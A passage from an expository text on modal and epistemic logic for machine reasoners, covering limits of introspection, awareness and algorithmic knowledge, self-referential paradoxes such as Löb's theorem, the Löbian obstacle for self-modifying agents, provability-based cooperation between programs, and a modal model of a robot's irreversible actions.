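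Another way is to limit how far a contradiction spreads. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) proposes a logic of local reasoning, in which an agent is a "society of minds" with separate clusters of beliefs. The knowledge base believes whatever at least one cluster supports. If the engineers' entries go into different clusters, the base believes that valve 7 is open and also believes that it is not, which violates the consistency axiom. But no cluster supports both at once, so the base does not believe the contradiction, and its answers about other valves stay useful. However, it can no longer always combine two of its beliefs into one.

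### What introspection costs

If its sentences are propositional, the base can always determine whether p follows from them, by checking every combination of truth values if necessary. Davis and Morgenstern note that this problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Reporting the result takes almost no extra computation. Once the base has established that p does not follow, it can answer "I do not know p" and "I know that I do not know p" without further search.

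A knowledge base that uses first-order logic, which has expressions such as "every pump" and "some valve", cannot fully implement negative introspection. If p follows from the stored sentences, a systematic search will eventually find a proof, and the base can then report that it believes p. If p doesn't follow, the search may never end. If some procedure could confirm every case in which a sentence doesn't follow, the base could run it alongside the proof search, and one of the two would always finish. Together they would decide what follows in first-order logic, and Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

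So a first-order base can have positive introspection without full negative introspection, even when its sensors work correctly. The base can find and record a proof, but a finite search may be unable to detect that no proof exists. For the same reason, no procedure can always confirm that a first-order base is consistent. A designer can restore full negative introspection by restricting the language, for example by replacing "every pump" with a finite list of pumps.

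Davis and Morgenstern also assume, even in the propositional case, that all the stored sentences are true. If some are false and we count only what follows from the true ones as knowledge, the base can fail to know p without knowing that it doesn't, much like the monitor with the stuck sensor.

A separate computational problem arises when a program reasons about knowledge in general, for instance to check whether a specification such as "the base knows p but doesn't know that it knows q" is satisfiable, meaning that some model makes it true. The stronger introspection axioms make this check easier. For a single agent, satisfiability is NP-complete in S5 and KD45 and PSPACE-complete in S4. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder, though nobody has proved it.

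The difference comes from the size of the models. In S5 and KD45, every formula is equivalent to one without nested operators, because the system's view of its own knowledge or beliefs is complete and correct. Any satisfiable formula with n symbols has a model with roughly n worlds, so a program can guess one and check it quickly. In S4, what the system knows can change from one accessible world to the next, and some short formulas are true only in models with exponentially many worlds. S5 loses its advantage with two or more agents, because the nested operators in a statement like "Alice knows that Bob knows" can't be removed in the same way.

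Stable expansions are harder to compute than models of S5. After guessing which beliefs the base has, a program must still check what follows and what doesn't, and each check is a hard problem. Rosati proved that in the propositional case, reasoning about only-knowing is as hard as reasoning in autoepistemic logic, and both are at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

### A base that stores the product of two primes

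Suppose the base stores the rules of arithmetic and a number N, the product of two different 300-digit primes, but not the primes themselves. Does the smaller prime end in 3? The answer follows from what the base stores, since the smaller prime is the same number in every accessible world. By the truth condition for K, the base knows the answer. But no known method would let an ordinary computer find it in a feasible time, and widely used encryption depends on this difficulty.

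Logical omniscience, the assumption that a machine knows every theorem, is harmless for a controller that only reacts to its input, but it causes practical problems for a knowledge base that has to answer questions. Suppose the knowledge base is asked whether a large number is prime and hasn't worked out the answer. It should reply "I do not know", but under the logic that reply is false. In first-order logic, the search for an answer may never end. Here it would end once every possible divisor had been tried, but that would take too long to be useful.

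*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) proposes asking whether the system has an algorithm that answers such questions in a reasonable amount of time. The paper raises the worry that omniscience might return through principles such as "if you can compute f and g efficiently, you can compute their sum efficiently". Such a principle extends what the system can compute, but each use adds to the running time. Combining a fixed number of efficient steps gives another efficient procedure, and no known combination of this kind factors large numbers.

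### Limiting knowledge to what the system is aware of

Fagin and Halpern's logic of awareness starts from the idea that a system must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Write Ap for "the system is aware of p", and let K stand for implicit knowledge, defined by accessible worlds as before. Explicit knowledge, Ep, combines the two:

Ep ↔ (Kp ∧ Ap)

In the general version, the designer can assign any set of sentences to A at each world. A common choice is to give the system a vocabulary and count it as aware of a sentence if the vocabulary contains all the basic terms in that sentence. Song (2022) computes awareness directly from the agent's belief base, so the designer doesn't need to assign it separately.

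Suppose that K obeys S5 and that awareness depends on vocabulary. The axioms for explicit knowledge are then as follows:

| Principle | Does it hold for E? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | yes | A system aware of p → q is aware of q |
| Necessitation | no | A theorem may contain terms the system lacks |
| Factivity | yes | Explicit knowledge is also implicit knowledge |
| Positive introspection | only if the system knows what it is aware of | Knowing Ep requires knowing Ap |
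| Negative introspection | no | A system unaware of p is also unaware of ¬Ep |

Negative introspection survives in a restricted form, for claims the system is aware of:

(Ap ∧ ¬Ep) → E¬Ep

The proof is short. If the system is aware of p but does not explicitly know it, then it does not implicitly know it either. By negative introspection for K, it implicitly knows that it does not implicitly know p. Explicit knowledge requires implicit knowledge, so it also implicitly knows ¬Ep. Since it has every term in ¬Ep, it knows ¬Ep explicitly too.

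Positive introspection needs its own justification. The background section derived it for S5 from the properties of the relation. *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (2025) derives it from the axioms alone, which shows what each step needs:

1. Kp → ¬K¬Kp (from factivity)
2. ¬K¬Kp → K¬K¬Kp (negative introspection)
3. K¬K¬Kp → KKp (from negative introspection, necessitation and distribution)

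The derivation of positive introspection fails when E replaces K, because it uses necessitation and unrestricted negative introspection, neither of which holds for E. Positive introspection still holds for E because the system is aware of the same things in all accessible worlds. A knowledge base whose vocabulary is part of its contents meets this condition, since its contents are the same in all the worlds it has not ruled out.

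*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) argues that the definition of explicit knowledge is too broad. In its example, a student in a geometry exam has to say whether an angle is 30 degrees. The answer depends on a fact about exterior angles that she has learned but that doesn't come to mind. She implicitly knows that the angle is 30 degrees, because this follows from what she has learned, and the question makes her aware of that proposition. By the definition, she therefore knows it explicitly, even though she can't work it out.

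They fix this by changing the set of worlds in which a statement must be true for the student to know it explicitly. Suppose she is unaware of an intermediate result r. She then does not distinguish the actual world from one that differs only in that r is false. From that second world, she cannot rule out a third where the angle is not 30 degrees. She explicitly knows the answer only if it is true in every world reached by such a chain, so she does not explicitly know it. A classmate who is aware of r distinguishes the first two worlds and knows the answer. In the repaired logic, factivity and positive introspection hold for explicit knowledge, but negative introspection fails. Kubono and Tojo apply the same idea to a knowledge base, treating the information currently in focus as its awareness, and require that explicit knowledge come from inferences within that focus.

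Neither version solves the problem of the two primes. The base has all the terms in "the last digit of the smaller prime is 3" and can have every rule of arithmetic in focus, so it lacks only the time to work out the answer. Kubono and Tojo set such cases aside, giving the example of a chess player who knows the rules but overlooks a checkmate.

Awareness is more useful for questions that contain unfamiliar terms. In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026), a system is ignorant whether p if it has ruled out neither p nor ¬p, or if it does not grasp the topic of p. An example adapted from Stalnaker is William III of England, who had views on avoiding war with France but no concept of nuclear war. By this definition, he was ignorant even of the trivial truth that England either could or could not avoid a nuclear war with France. A knowledge base should distinguish the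 two cases in its answers. If it has no information about a pump, it should ask for an inspection, and if "cavitation" is not in its vocabulary, it should ask for a definition.

To represent that its vocabulary is incomplete, a knowledge base needs a logic that can express "I know that there are facts I am unaware of." Halpern and Rêgo (2006), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, point out that the standard logics cannot express this unless there is a specific fact that the agent knows it is unaware of. They add quantifiers over sentences to express the general claim.

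In *Knowing that you do not know everything*, Rathke (2026) argues for a limit on such knowledge. He drops necessitation and assumes only that whatever a system knows is true (factivity) and that it knows whatever follows from any single thing it knows. Let t be a trivial truth. If the system knew ¬Kt, then by factivity it would not know t. But t follows from ¬Kt, as it does from everything, so the system would also know t, which is a contradiction. Therefore K¬Kt is never true. Rathke concludes that an agent cannot know whether it knows everything, even after it learns something that shows it did not know everything before.

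The theorem is weaker than that conclusion. By Rathke's second assumption, a system that knows anything knows t, so ¬Kt is true only in worlds where the system knows nothing. The system cannot know that it is in such a world. A knowledge base that knows some trivial truths is never in one, and it can know that it doesn't know whether pump 1 is faulty.

### Knowledge as the output of an algorithm

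Algorithmic knowledge, which Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed in 1994, deals directly with the two primes. In the simple version given in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, the model contains an algorithm that takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The system has algorithmic knowledge of p, written Xp here, if the algorithm returns "Yes" for p. The algorithm is sound if it returns "Yes" only when p is true in all accessible worlds and "No" only when p is false in at least one of them; it may return "?" in either case.

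Suppose the algorithm may use at most a million steps. For "7 divides N", it performs one division and returns a definite answer. For "the last digit of the smaller prime is 3", it runs out of steps and returns "?", so the base lacks algorithmic knowledge of the answer. But if someone supplies a 300-digit number and asks whether it divides N, the algorithm again needs only one division, so the base can check a proposed factor even though it can't find one within the step limit.

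How much introspection remains depends on the algorithm. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* notes that algorithmic knowledge has no nontrivial logical properties unless we restrict the class of algorithms. An algorithm might return "Yes" for p and "?" for Xp because nobody programmed it to handle questions about itself.

A designer can add this ability. For the question Xp, the program runs the algorithm on p, returns "Yes" if the result is "Yes", and returns "No" otherwise. For ¬Xp, it swaps the two answers. If the algorithm always stops and gives the same result for the same contents, both introspection axioms hold for X, with no restriction to claims the system is aware of. This works even in first-order logic, because ¬Xp means only that a limited search did not return "Yes". The limit should count steps rather than seconds, since a busy machine could otherwise answer "Yes" to p at one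 moment and "No" to Xp at the next. It should also apply only to the search for p, which could otherwise use up all the steps and leave none for the levels of introspection above it.

Reporting ¬Kp, that p does not follow from the stored sentences, is harder. The base can do this only when the algorithm returns "No". *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* notes that sound algorithmic knowledge is a special case of awareness. The system can be treated as aware of the sentences for which the algorithm returns "Yes" or "No". If it implicitly knows p and is aware of p, soundness rules out "No", so the algorithm returns "Yes". Negative introspection about what follows is then limited to sentences the system is aware of, just as the logic of awareness limited it to the system's vocabulary.

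*Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* examines systems that draw conclusions by a fixed set of rules, which can be chosen so that the algorithm runs efficiently. If the rules can produce only a limited number of sentences from the base's contents, the program can derive them all and so establish that no other sentence is derivable by those rules. Other sentences may still follow by different rules.

The logic of algorithmic knowledge treats "No" and "?" alike, since Xp is false in both cases, but they call for different actions from the engineer. After a "No", more computing will not help, and someone has to inspect the pump. After a "?", letting the program run longer may be enough.

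## A theorem prover that reasons about itself

The knowledge base could answer "do you know p?" by running its search for p again. Suppose we instead ask it about a sentence g, which means "the system does not know this sentence". If the system knows g, then g is true, because knowledge is factive, and so the system does not know g. This is a contradiction, so the system does not know g. But that is what g means, so we have proved g. A system that can derive this proof also comes to know g, which contradicts the conclusion that it does not.

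In *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (2003), Bolander calls this the knower paradox and traces it to a 1960 paper by Kaplan and Montague. The paradox matters for any program that reasons about its own knowledge in classical logic, because such a program can derive any statement from a single contradiction.

### How a system can form the sentence

In ordinary propositional modal logic, K attaches only to a formula that is already complete, so no formula can contain itself. A formula g that is provably equivalent to ¬Kg would cause the same trouble, but S5 has no such formula. A model with a single world, accessible from itself, shows why. Its accessibility relation is reflexive, serial, transitive and Euclidean, so every theorem of S5 and of KD45 is true at that world. Kg and Bel g both have the same truth value as g there, so if g ↔ ¬Kg or g ↔ ¬Bel g were a theorem of either logic,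 g would have the same truth value as its own negation. The model also shows that both logics are consistent, since no contradiction is true at any world.

A theorem prover with a little arithmetic can also reason about its own sentences, because they are strings of symbols and strings can be coded as numbers. Bolander therefore treats K as a predicate that applies to the *name* of a sentence, instead of an operator that applies to the sentence itself. The system can then express claims like "some of my beliefs are false" or "Alice knows at least as much about skiing as I do". These claims need a variable that ranges over sentences, and an operator can't attach to such a variable.

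With names comes self-reference, even if the language has no word for "this". Let d be the function that takes the name of a formula with one blank in it, fills the blank with that very name, and returns the name of the resulting sentence. The construction then has three steps:

1. Take the formula "the system does not know the sentence named d(x)", where x is the blank. Let n be the name of this formula.
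2. Fill the blank with n. The result is the sentence "the system does not know the sentence named d(n)". Call it g.
3. By the definition of d, d(n) is the name of g.

So g is true exactly when the system does not know g, and the system can prove this by arithmetic. As before, we write this as g ↔ ¬Kg.

A simple statement of ignorance can become self-referential by accident. In one of Bolander's examples, a robot has to move a striped block that it has no information about. It would be useful for the robot to record "I know nothing about the striped block", meaning that it knows no sentence containing the term for the striped block. But this sentence contains the term too. If the robot knows the sentence, then the sentence is true, so the robot does not know it. Entering the sentence as something the robot knows therefore makes the knowledge base inconsistent. Bolander's remedy is to define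 "about" differently.

### Montague's theorem

Montague showed in 1963 that factivity, necessitation and this sentence are contradictory. The derivation takes four lines:

1. Kg → ¬Kg (factivity gives Kg → g, and g implies ¬Kg)
2. ¬Kg (from 1, because a claim that implies its own negation is false)
3. g (from 2, because g is equivalent to ¬Kg)
4. Kg (from 3, by necessitation), which contradicts 2

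The argument doesn't use distribution or either introspection axiom, so a designer can't avoid its conclusion by choosing S4 or S4.2 over S5. S5 is still safe for the simple processor, where K is an operator in the designer's language and the processor doesn't prove anything.

Suppose we weaken necessitation, so that the system knows every theorem of arithmetic but not automatically every theorem about its own knowledge. Line 4 then fails, because the proof of g used factivity, which isn't a theorem of arithmetic. But the contradiction returns if the system also knows that its knowledge of g would be factive, so that K(Kg → g) is true. The system knows by arithmetic that g is equivalent to ¬Kg. This equivalence and Kg → g together imply g, so by the distribution axiom the system knows g, which leads to the same contradiction as before. The system's knowledge can therefore be factive only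 if the system doesn't know that Kg → g.

### Löb's theorem

Beliefs can be false, so Montague's derivation doesn't apply to Bel. A different self-referential sentence, which Martin Löb used in 1955 to answer a question about provability, causes trouble for belief. For any claim p, the method of the previous derivation gives a sentence h that means "if the system believes this sentence, then p". In symbols, h ↔ (Bel h → p). Then:

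1. h → (Bel h → p) (the meaning of h)
2. Bel(h → (Bel h → p)) (from 1, by necessitation)
3. Bel h → Bel(Bel h → p) (from 2, by distribution)
4. Bel(Bel h → p) → (Bel Bel h → Bel p) (distribution)
5. Bel h → Bel Bel h (positive introspection)
6. Bel h → Bel p (from 3, 4 and 5)
7. (Bel p → p) → h (from 6: if Bel p implies p, then Bel h implies p, which is what h means)
8. Bel((Bel p → p) → h) (from 7, by necessitation)
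9. Bel(Bel p → p) → Bel h (from 8, by distribution)
10. Bel(Bel p → p) → Bel p (from 9 and 6)

Line 10 is Löb's theorem. If the system believes "if I believe p, then p is true", it believes p. Suppose p is "valve 7 is closed". A system that trusts its own judgement on this point must already believe that the valve is closed. If it also trusts its judgement about "valve 7 is open", it believes that too.

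Raymond Smullyan worked out this reading of the theorem in 1986. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) reports that Smullyan saw a complete parallel between logicians who believe propositions and mathematical systems that prove them. He called a reasoner "modest" if it trusts only the particular beliefs it has reasons for, rather than its beliefs in general.

Consistent belief with positive introspection now fails in three steps. Write ⊥ for a contradiction.

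1. Bel ⊥ → ⊥ (consistency, since ¬Bel ⊥ means the same)
2. Bel(Bel ⊥ → ⊥) (from 1, by necessitation)
3. Bel ⊥ (from 2, by Löb's theorem), which contradicts 1

KD45 contains all the axioms this argument needs. As the background section explained, it also has the theorem Bel(Bel p → p), so by Löb's theorem the system believes every p. The same conditional is harmless in the stable sets of autoepistemic logic because their language treats Bel as an operator and contains no sentence h.

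The second step requires the system to *believe* that it is consistent. If the system is consistent but has no belief about whether it is, no contradiction follows.

### Provability logic

For a theorem prover that works in arithmetic, □p means "the prover can prove p". Distribution holds because the prover can chain two proofs. Necessitation and positive introspection hold because the prover can check a finished proof with a finite arithmetic calculation. So Löb's theorem also holds. The logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, consists of distribution, necessitation and Löb's theorem as an axiom, □(□p → p) → □p.

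As stated in the background section, the frame property for this axiom is that the relation is transitive and has no endless chains of arrows. To see why this property makes the axiom valid, suppose that □(□p → p) is true at w but □p is false. Then p is false at some world accessible from w. Since there are no endless chains, we can choose such a world v from which no further world with p false is accessible. So □p is true at v. Since v is accessible from w, □p → p is also true at v. Therefore p is true at v, which contradicts the choice of v.

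No world in such a frame is accessible from itself, because repeating that arrow would form an endless chain, so the relation isn't reflexive. It isn't serial either, because every path ends at a world with no outgoing arrows. At that world the prover "proves" everything, including ⊥.

Unlike S5, GL does have a formula equivalent to its own unprovability. It is ¬□⊥, "the prover is consistent". Here is a check on three worlds, where each world has arrows to all the worlds with lower numbers, and g stands for ¬□⊥:

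| World | Accessible worlds | □⊥ | g | □g | ¬□g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | true | false | true | false |
| 1 | 0 | false | true | false | true |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | false | true | false | true |

The columns for g and ¬□g agree at every world. This is a small example of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A consistent prover of this kind can't prove that it is consistent, so it can't prove that it isn't at world 0.

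Negative introspection does even worse. A consistent prover can never prove of *any* sentence, even 0 = 1, that it can't prove it. A prover that can't prove some sentence p is consistent, because an inconsistent one proves everything. The prover can carry out this reasoning itself, so if it proved that it can't prove p, it would also prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent prover can do. The first-order knowledge base lacked only *full* negative introspection, but a prover that reasons only in GL can't establish any instance of it. Like the algorithm with a step limit in the previous section, it can still establish that a search of a million steps finds no proof of p, by running the search.

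GL describes well what a theorem prover can prove about itself, but it is a poor logic of knowledge because □p → p isn't a theorem. If the prover's axioms are true, everything it proves is true, and people who accept the axioms may well accept this too. But by Löb's theorem, the prover can prove □p → p only when it can already prove p.

### Dropping positive introspection

In a preprint, Ahrenbach looks for a logic that allows self-reference while keeping knowledge true and belief consistent. He says a logic "crashes" if it derives Löb's theorem for an operator whose accessibility relation is serial or reflexive, and he shows that S4, S5 and KD45 all crash once self-referential sentences are available. To avoid this, he gives up positive introspection. He also considers giving up factivity, but thinks this goes against the whole history of Western philosophy. He argues that without consistency,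 a logic of belief would merely describe the psychology of agents who sometimes contradict themselves.

Both of his "Löb-safe" logics have distribution and necessitation for K and Bel, factivity for K and consistency for Bel, and in both the system believes whatever it knows. They differ in a further condition on belief:

- In the stronger logic, Bel p → ⟨Bel⟩Kp: if the system believes p, then for all it believes, it knows p.
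- In the weaker logic, Bel p → ⟨K⟩Kp: if the system believes p, then for all it knows, it knows p.

Stalnaker's axiom is stronger than either. It says that if a system believes something, it believes that it knows it (Bel p → Bel Kp). Ahrenbach rejects the axiom because it brings back positive introspection. If the system believes p, then by the axiom it believes Kp, and since knowing implies believing, it also believes Bel p. He adds that a cautious agent shouldn't regard all its beliefs as knowledge, which was also the objection in the case of the monitor that might have a stuck sensor.

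The proposal fails for knowledge. K still has factivity and necessitation, which are all that Montague's derivation needs. Ahrenbach argues that advanced agents can form self-referential sentences, and he notes that these can contain K as easily as Bel. Once g is in the language, both logics are inconsistent. His definition of safety does not cover this problem because it concerns only Löb's theorem, and his proof checks only the belief operator.

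The models give the same result: g ↔ ¬Kg cannot be true at every world of a reflexive frame. Suppose it were. If g were false at some world, Kg would be true there, and then by reflexivity g would be true there, a contradiction. So g is true at every world. But then Kg is also true at every world, which makes g false.

Ahrenbach also gives a model in which Löb's theorem fails for Bel. In it, v is the only world accessible from either w or v. This doesn't show that the logic can handle self-reference, because Bel b has the same truth value as b at v, so the model can't contain a sentence b that is equivalent to ¬Bel b. KD45 also has models of this kind, yet it crashes.

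What does survive is a belief operator on its own with distribution, necessitation and consistency. Let there be two worlds, u and v, each of which sees only the other:

```
┌─────────┐        ┌─────────┐
│    u    │ <────► │    v    │
│    b    │        │   ¬b    │
└─────────┘        └─────────┘
```

The relation is serial, so consistency holds, and the self-referential sentence has a stable truth value at each world:

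| Formula | At u | At v |
|---|---|---|
| b | true | false |
| Bel b | false | true |
| ¬Bel b | true | false |
| Bel Bel b | true | false |

However, the system is wrong about its own beliefs at both worlds. At v it believes b without believing that it believes it, and at u it believes that it believes b when it doesn't. These two worlds also can't model every self-referential sentence. Suppose a sentence c means "the system does not believe that it believes this". Two steps from u lead back to u, so Bel Bel c has the same truth value there as c, and c would have to be equivalent to its own negation. A ring of four worlds, each of which sees only the next, can model both b and c. Each new sentence requires either a check of this kind or a general proof that the axioms stay consistent.

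### Trusting oneself and one's successors

The practical difficulty appears when a system has to decide whether to rely on conclusions it hasn't reached yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff discussed this difficulty for programs that modify themselves in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", and called it the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose a program runs a chemical plant and takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. Before handing over to a successor that works in the same way, from the same axioms, it must prove that the successor's actions will be safe. Let p be "opening valve 7 tomorrow is safe". The program needs to prove □p → p, which means that if the successor can prove that opening the valve is safe, then it is. By Löb's theorem, the program can prove this only if it can already prove p. It would therefore have to prove in advance that every action the successor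 might take is safe. If the designer instead adds □p → p as an axiom for every p, and □ also covers proofs from the new axioms, the program's axioms become inconsistent.

Keeping the old program doesn't avoid the problem, because relying on its own future proofs requires the same kind of assumption. A system with stronger axioms can prove that the theorems of a weaker system are true. For instance, we can add to arithmetic the principle that everything provable in plain arithmetic is true. The extended system can then prove that plain arithmetic's theorems are true, but not that its own theorems are. Each successor built this way is therefore weaker than the one before.

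Limits on proof length don't remove the obstacle by themselves either. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for provers with bounded resources.

#### Typed languages and restricted axioms

One way out is to sort sentences into levels, as Alfred Tarski did for truth. Sentences at level 0 don't mention knowledge, and K₀ applies only to them. Sentences that contain K₀ are at level 1, K₁ applies to those, and so on. The sentence "the system does not know₀ this" would be at level 1, where K₀ doesn't apply, so it is true without causing a contradiction, and the system can know₁ it. But no single sentence then covers the system's knowledge at all levels. A system that uses the first five levels can express trust in a successor that uses the first four, so each generation again loses a level.

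Another option is to keep one language but restrict the axioms to certain sentences. Restricting factivity alone isn't enough. If Kp → p is an axiom only when p is about the plant and doesn't mention knowledge, Montague's derivation fails because g mentions knowledge, but Löb's still works if positive introspection, distribution and necessitation hold for every sentence. When p is "valve 7 is closed", the axiom Kp → p leads to Kp, and then to p. The system would prove that the valve is closed, and by the same route that it is open.

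Bolander avoids this by restricting all the axioms to a chosen set of sentences. To decide which sentences are safe, he draws an arrow from each sentence to the sentences it refers to. "The robot knows that it does not know that the black block is on the dotted block" leads in a few steps to a sentence about blocks, and the path ends there. A path from g leads back to g. A sentence is self-referential if it lies on such a loop. He also has a shortcut for proving consistency. The principle Kp ↔ p is absurd as an account of knowledge, but for a suitable set of sentences it implies factivity, distribution and both introspection axioms. If the principle is consistent for that set, those axioms are too. The one-world model earlier in this section used the same idea.

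#### Degrees of belief

Another way to avoid Löb's theorem is to define belief in terms of probability. Suppose that Bel p means that the system's probability for p is above 90 per cent. If p and p → q each have a probability of 95 per cent, the probability of q may be only 90 per cent, so the distribution axiom fails, and so does the derivation of Löb's theorem, which depends on it. Abram Demski's *Comparing Payor and Löb* (2025) points out that trust is also clearly different from belief in this setting. A system can be almost certain that its opinion about p is accurate while giving p a very low probability.

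Can a system know its own probabilities, though? Kumar's *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) summarises a result of Paul Christiano from 2012. Any consistent theory has a coherent assignment of probabilities P to its sentences, including sentences about P itself, with this property:

- If a < P(p) < b, then the system gives probability 1 to the claim that a < P(p) < b.

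The system knows each of its probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. An example is a sentence that means "my probability for this sentence is below a half". If the probability were below a half, the system would be certain of this, and so certain of the sentence. If it were above a half, the system would be certain that the sentence was false. Both cases are contradictions, so the probability is exactly a half. The system is certain that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but unsure whether it is below 0.5.

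Demski concludes in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) that there is no Löbian obstacle to probabilistic self-trust. No program can compute Christiano's assignment, which is a drawback in a design. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is computable. It sets prices on sentences, as a betting market does, and revises them as proofs come in, so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited gains at limited risk. Its prices come to reflect trust in its own later prices. This guarantee applies only in the long run, so a program that must decide today whether to open a valve has no bound on how wrong its current prices are.

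### Payor's lemma and cooperation between programs

Löb's theorem also has a constructive use. If a designer can make □x → x provable for some desirable x, then x is provable too, and therefore true if the prover is sound.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In this version, the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but a trivial difference in the code would then prevent cooperation. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues used provability logic to build programs that can cooperate without having identical code. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent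 cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. To see why, let x be the statement "both cooperate". If x is provable, each program can prove that the other cooperates, so both do. This argument proves □x → x. By Löb's theorem, x is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

James Payor found a lemma that gives a similar result with weaker assumptions. If □(□x → x) → x is a theorem, then so is x. Andrew Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) sets out the proof in six lines:

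1. x → (□x → x) (a tautology)
2. □x → □(□x → x) (from 1, by necessitation and distribution)
3. □(□x → x) → x (assumption)
4. □x → x (from 2 and 3)
5. □(□x → x) (from 4, by necessitation)
6. x (from 5 and 3)

The proof needs neither positive introspection nor the extra sentence h, so the lemma holds for any accessibility relation. A reader's comment on Critch's earlier post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), explains why using possible worlds. Suppose that x is false at some world u. By the assumption, □(□x → x) is false at u, so u has access to a world v where □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning gives a world w, accessible from v, where x is false. But □x is true at v, so x must be true at w, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't require w to be accessible from u.

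Critch applies the lemma to groups. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and let □x mean that every member can prove x, possibly from different axioms. The group is called trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that everyone cooperates if every member can prove that everyone will. Each member cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy, so if all of them can prove this, all of them cooperate. That conditional is the lemma's assumption, and it follows from the lemma that everyone provably cooperates. Critch counts about six lines of logic for this proof, compared with about eighteen for one that proves Löb's theorem first.

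Commenters on the post noticed that the conditional □x → x is also true when □x is false. If the members could prove that there is no proof of cooperation, they would count the group as trustworthy and cooperate for that reason. This can't happen, because a consistent prover never proves that something is unprovable, but that limitation is an odd foundation for a principle of trust.

Payor's rule is also less new than it looks, because a program that follows it behaves exactly as FairBot does. Let A be "the first program cooperates" and B "its opponent cooperates". The rule makes A equivalent to □(□A → B), and *Is there only one FairBot* explains that in GL, A is then equivalent to □B. If B is provable, so is □A → B, and A follows. For the converse, A is equivalent to a statement of the form "it is provable that ...", so by positive introspection (transitivity) A implies □A and □□A. A also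 implies □(□A → B), from which distribution gives □□A → □B, and hence □B. An opponent therefore can't exploit the program, provided that what the program proves is true. This guarantee uses transitivity, although Payor's lemma does not.

Both kinds of FairBot defect against a program that always defects, because a sound prover finds no proof that such a program cooperates. But in neither case can the prover prove that FairBot will defect. To do so, it would have to rule out that it is inconsistent, since an inconsistent prover proves everything, including that the opponent cooperates.

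Demski thinks Payor's lemma is most promising under uncertainty. Cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile, because a small difference in the axioms that two programs use can decide whether they cooperate, even if both programs treat both sets of axioms as almost certainly sound. Payor's lemma can be proved without the full distribution axiom, because line 2 of the proof requires only that if p → q is a theorem, then Bel p → Bel q is one too. This is plausible when Bel p means that the probability of p is above a threshold, since q is at least as probable as p whenever p → q is a theorem. Demski left open whether his assumptions are consistent in a language that can express statements about its own probabilities.

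Kumar argues that Christiano's probabilities satisfy them, and that a group then cooperates when the evidence for cooperation exceeds every member's threshold. He later called the framing of his post "somewhat confused". Christiano's principle doesn't settle whether the system takes a sentence whose probability is exactly at the threshold to be above it, so for two such sentences, the step from p → q to Bel p → Bel q needs a further argument.

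## A planner that represents what it could do

A planner needs a model of what it could bring about, because it works out what would follow from its actions rather than from axioms, as a theorem prover does. An accessibility relation can serve as that model if we now read wRv as "some action of the system leads from w to v". ◇p is true at w if p is true at some accessible world, so the system has an option that makes p true. □p, which no longer stands for provability, is true at w if p is true at every accessible world, so p will be true whatever the system does.

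### A robot and a vase

Suppose a robot moves between the left and right ends of a shelf, and a vase stands at the right end. The robot can wait, move to the other end or, when it is on the right, push the vase off the shelf and break it. There are four worlds:

```
┌──────────────┐        ┌──────────────┐
│      w1      │ <────► │      w2      │
│  robot left  │        │ robot right  │
│ vase intact  │        │ vase intact  │
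└──────────────┘        └──────────────┘
                               │
                               ▼
┌──────────────┐        ┌──────────────┐
│      w4      │ <────► │      w3      │
│  robot left  │        │ robot right  │
│ vase broken  │        │ vase broken  │
└──────────────┘        └──────────────┘
```

Each world also has an arrow to itself, because the robot can wait. The familiar properties of the relation now describe actions, and the answers depend on whether an arrow stands for one action or for a plan of any length:

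| Property | What it means for actions | Axiom | One action | Any plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | Some action is always available | □p → ◇p | yes | yes |
| Reflexive | The robot can leave things as they are | p → ◇p | yes | yes |
| Transitive | Several steps count as one option | ◇◇p → ◇p | no | yes |
| Symmetric | The robot can undo every action | p → □◇p | no | no |
| Euclidean | Any two reachable states are reachable from each other | ◇p → □◇p | no | no |

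From w1 the robot needs two actions to break the vase, so an arrow runs from w1 to w3 only if arrows stand for plans. Symmetry fails under both readings because the push leads from w2, where the vase is intact, to w3, and no plan from w3 makes it intact again. The Euclidean property fails for the same reason, since the robot can reach both w1 and w3 from w2 but cannot reach w1 from w3.

If arrows stand for plans, the relation is also convergent, because w3 is accessible from every world. Whatever the robot does, it can still reach a state that it could have reached by acting otherwise. Convergence fails if we add a chute that puts the intact vase permanently out of the robot's reach. A robot that has used the chute and one that has broken the vase can never reach the same state, so only S4 is left.

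The planner can use failures of the Euclidean axiom to test for irreversible actions. Before it pushes the vase, it can look for a claim that it could make true now but not afterwards. It can reach all four worlds from w2 but only two from w3. The test does not show that an action is bad, because harmless actions such as posting a letter can also be irreversible.

The results also depend on how much detail the worlds contain. Since a world includes the state of the system itself, a robot with a clock cannot leave the world unchanged, and a robot that remembers its whole history can never undo an action completely. A designer who wants reversible actions therefore has to say which claims the robot must be able to make true again. Seriality fails if the battery can run out, because a robot with a dead battery has no actions left.

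### Red or black

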